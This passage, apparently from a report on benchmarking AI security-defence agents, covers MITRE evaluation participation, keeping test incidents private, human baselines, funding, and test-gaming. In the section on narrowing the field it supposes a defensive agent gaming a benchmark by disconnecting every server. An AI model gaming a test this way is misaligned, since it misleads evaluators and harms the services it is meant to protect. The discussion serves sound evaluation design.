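MITRE's ATT&CK® Evaluations depend on vendors choosing to take part. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, announced that Microsoft would skip the 2025 round to concentrate on other work. Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, an article from the security vendor Exabeam, reports that participation fell from nearly 30 vendors to 11. MITRE responds that participation naturally varies with vendors' products and market needs. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that in September 2026 CrowdStrike, Palo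 Alto Networks and Sophos were among the vendors in a rival programme from the British company SE Labs. If a standard for agents were voluntary, vendors could likewise divide between rival programmes.

MITRE announced a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for its 2026 round. The programme tests complete security products, and no benchmark for language-model agents appears to have adopted its method. Its detailed results are still a useful example, especially for agents that vendors sell as part of a product.

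### Upkeep and independence

Tests quickly stop being useful because they become too easy or their contents leak. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the most difficult cyber range that the UK AI Security Institute had built. That range tested attack, but defensive tests have the same problem.

NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. For defensive agents, this would mean a set of incidents that only the operator can see. But testing a commercial model sends the evidence to the model's provider, so the operator would need an agreement that the provider won't keep it or train on it.

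Replacing every incident at once would break the comparison with earlier scores. An operator with 20 incidents could instead replace five a year and keep the other 15 to link the old and new versions. It could then publish the retired incidents with their answer keys and transcripts, so outsiders could check the quality of the test. If an incident leaks early, the operator can drop it from every agent's results and recalculate the scores from the stored files.

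Human baselines would help readers judge whether a score of 45% is good. Analysts should get the same evidence, tools and time limit as the agents, and a benchmark should test enough of them that one unusually good or bad analyst doesn't determine the result. Testing junior and senior analysts separately would be more informative than one human average.

A benchmark also needs checking against real SOC work. An agent could examine live alerts alongside the analysts, without permission to act, and researchers could compare its decisions with the results of the full investigation. If agents with higher benchmark scores don't miss fewer real attacks, the benchmark is measuring the wrong thing. The check would be slow, because if one alert in 500 were part of a real attack, 10,000 alerts would include only about 20 that were. Some attacks might also escape both the agent and the analysts.

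A common standard would need funding. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build. Vendors do have a reason, which helps explain why companies such as Simbian, Cisco and Alias Robotics run their own benchmarks. Their tests can be sound, but a common standard needs an operator that sells neither models nor security agents. Vendors could help fund it as long as they couldn't choose the incidents, see them in advance or block a bad result.

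Government is another possible source. Defense One (2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data using common metrics and scoring. It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more tasks, and the same arrangement would suit private incidents used to test defensive agents.

### Would one standard narrow the field?

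A single standard could encourage developers to optimise for the test instead of for real defence. This has already happened with security products. According to Techzine, MITRE added more harmless activity to its 2024 test round to make it realistic, and vendors responded with settings designed for MITRE's criteria instead of those they would use in practice. Some vendors' settings raised alerts for all kinds of harmless activity. A defensive agent could game a test in the same way, for example by disconnecting every server in a benchmark that didn't penalise lost service.

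The objection is strong against a single common test, but much weaker against common reporting. Two laboratories can record their results in the same format even if they test quite different incidents. Developers would find it harder to tune an agent to one test, because readers could see how it did on several. The records would also expose some of the gaming, since they would include false alarms and the effect on services.

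A common reporting standard would not produce the single ranking of agents that many buyers want. A ranking would need linked tests, and there is little evidence yet that defensive benchmarks agree well enough to link. The reporting requirements can be adopted before that evidence exists, and meeting them would make it much easier to collect.
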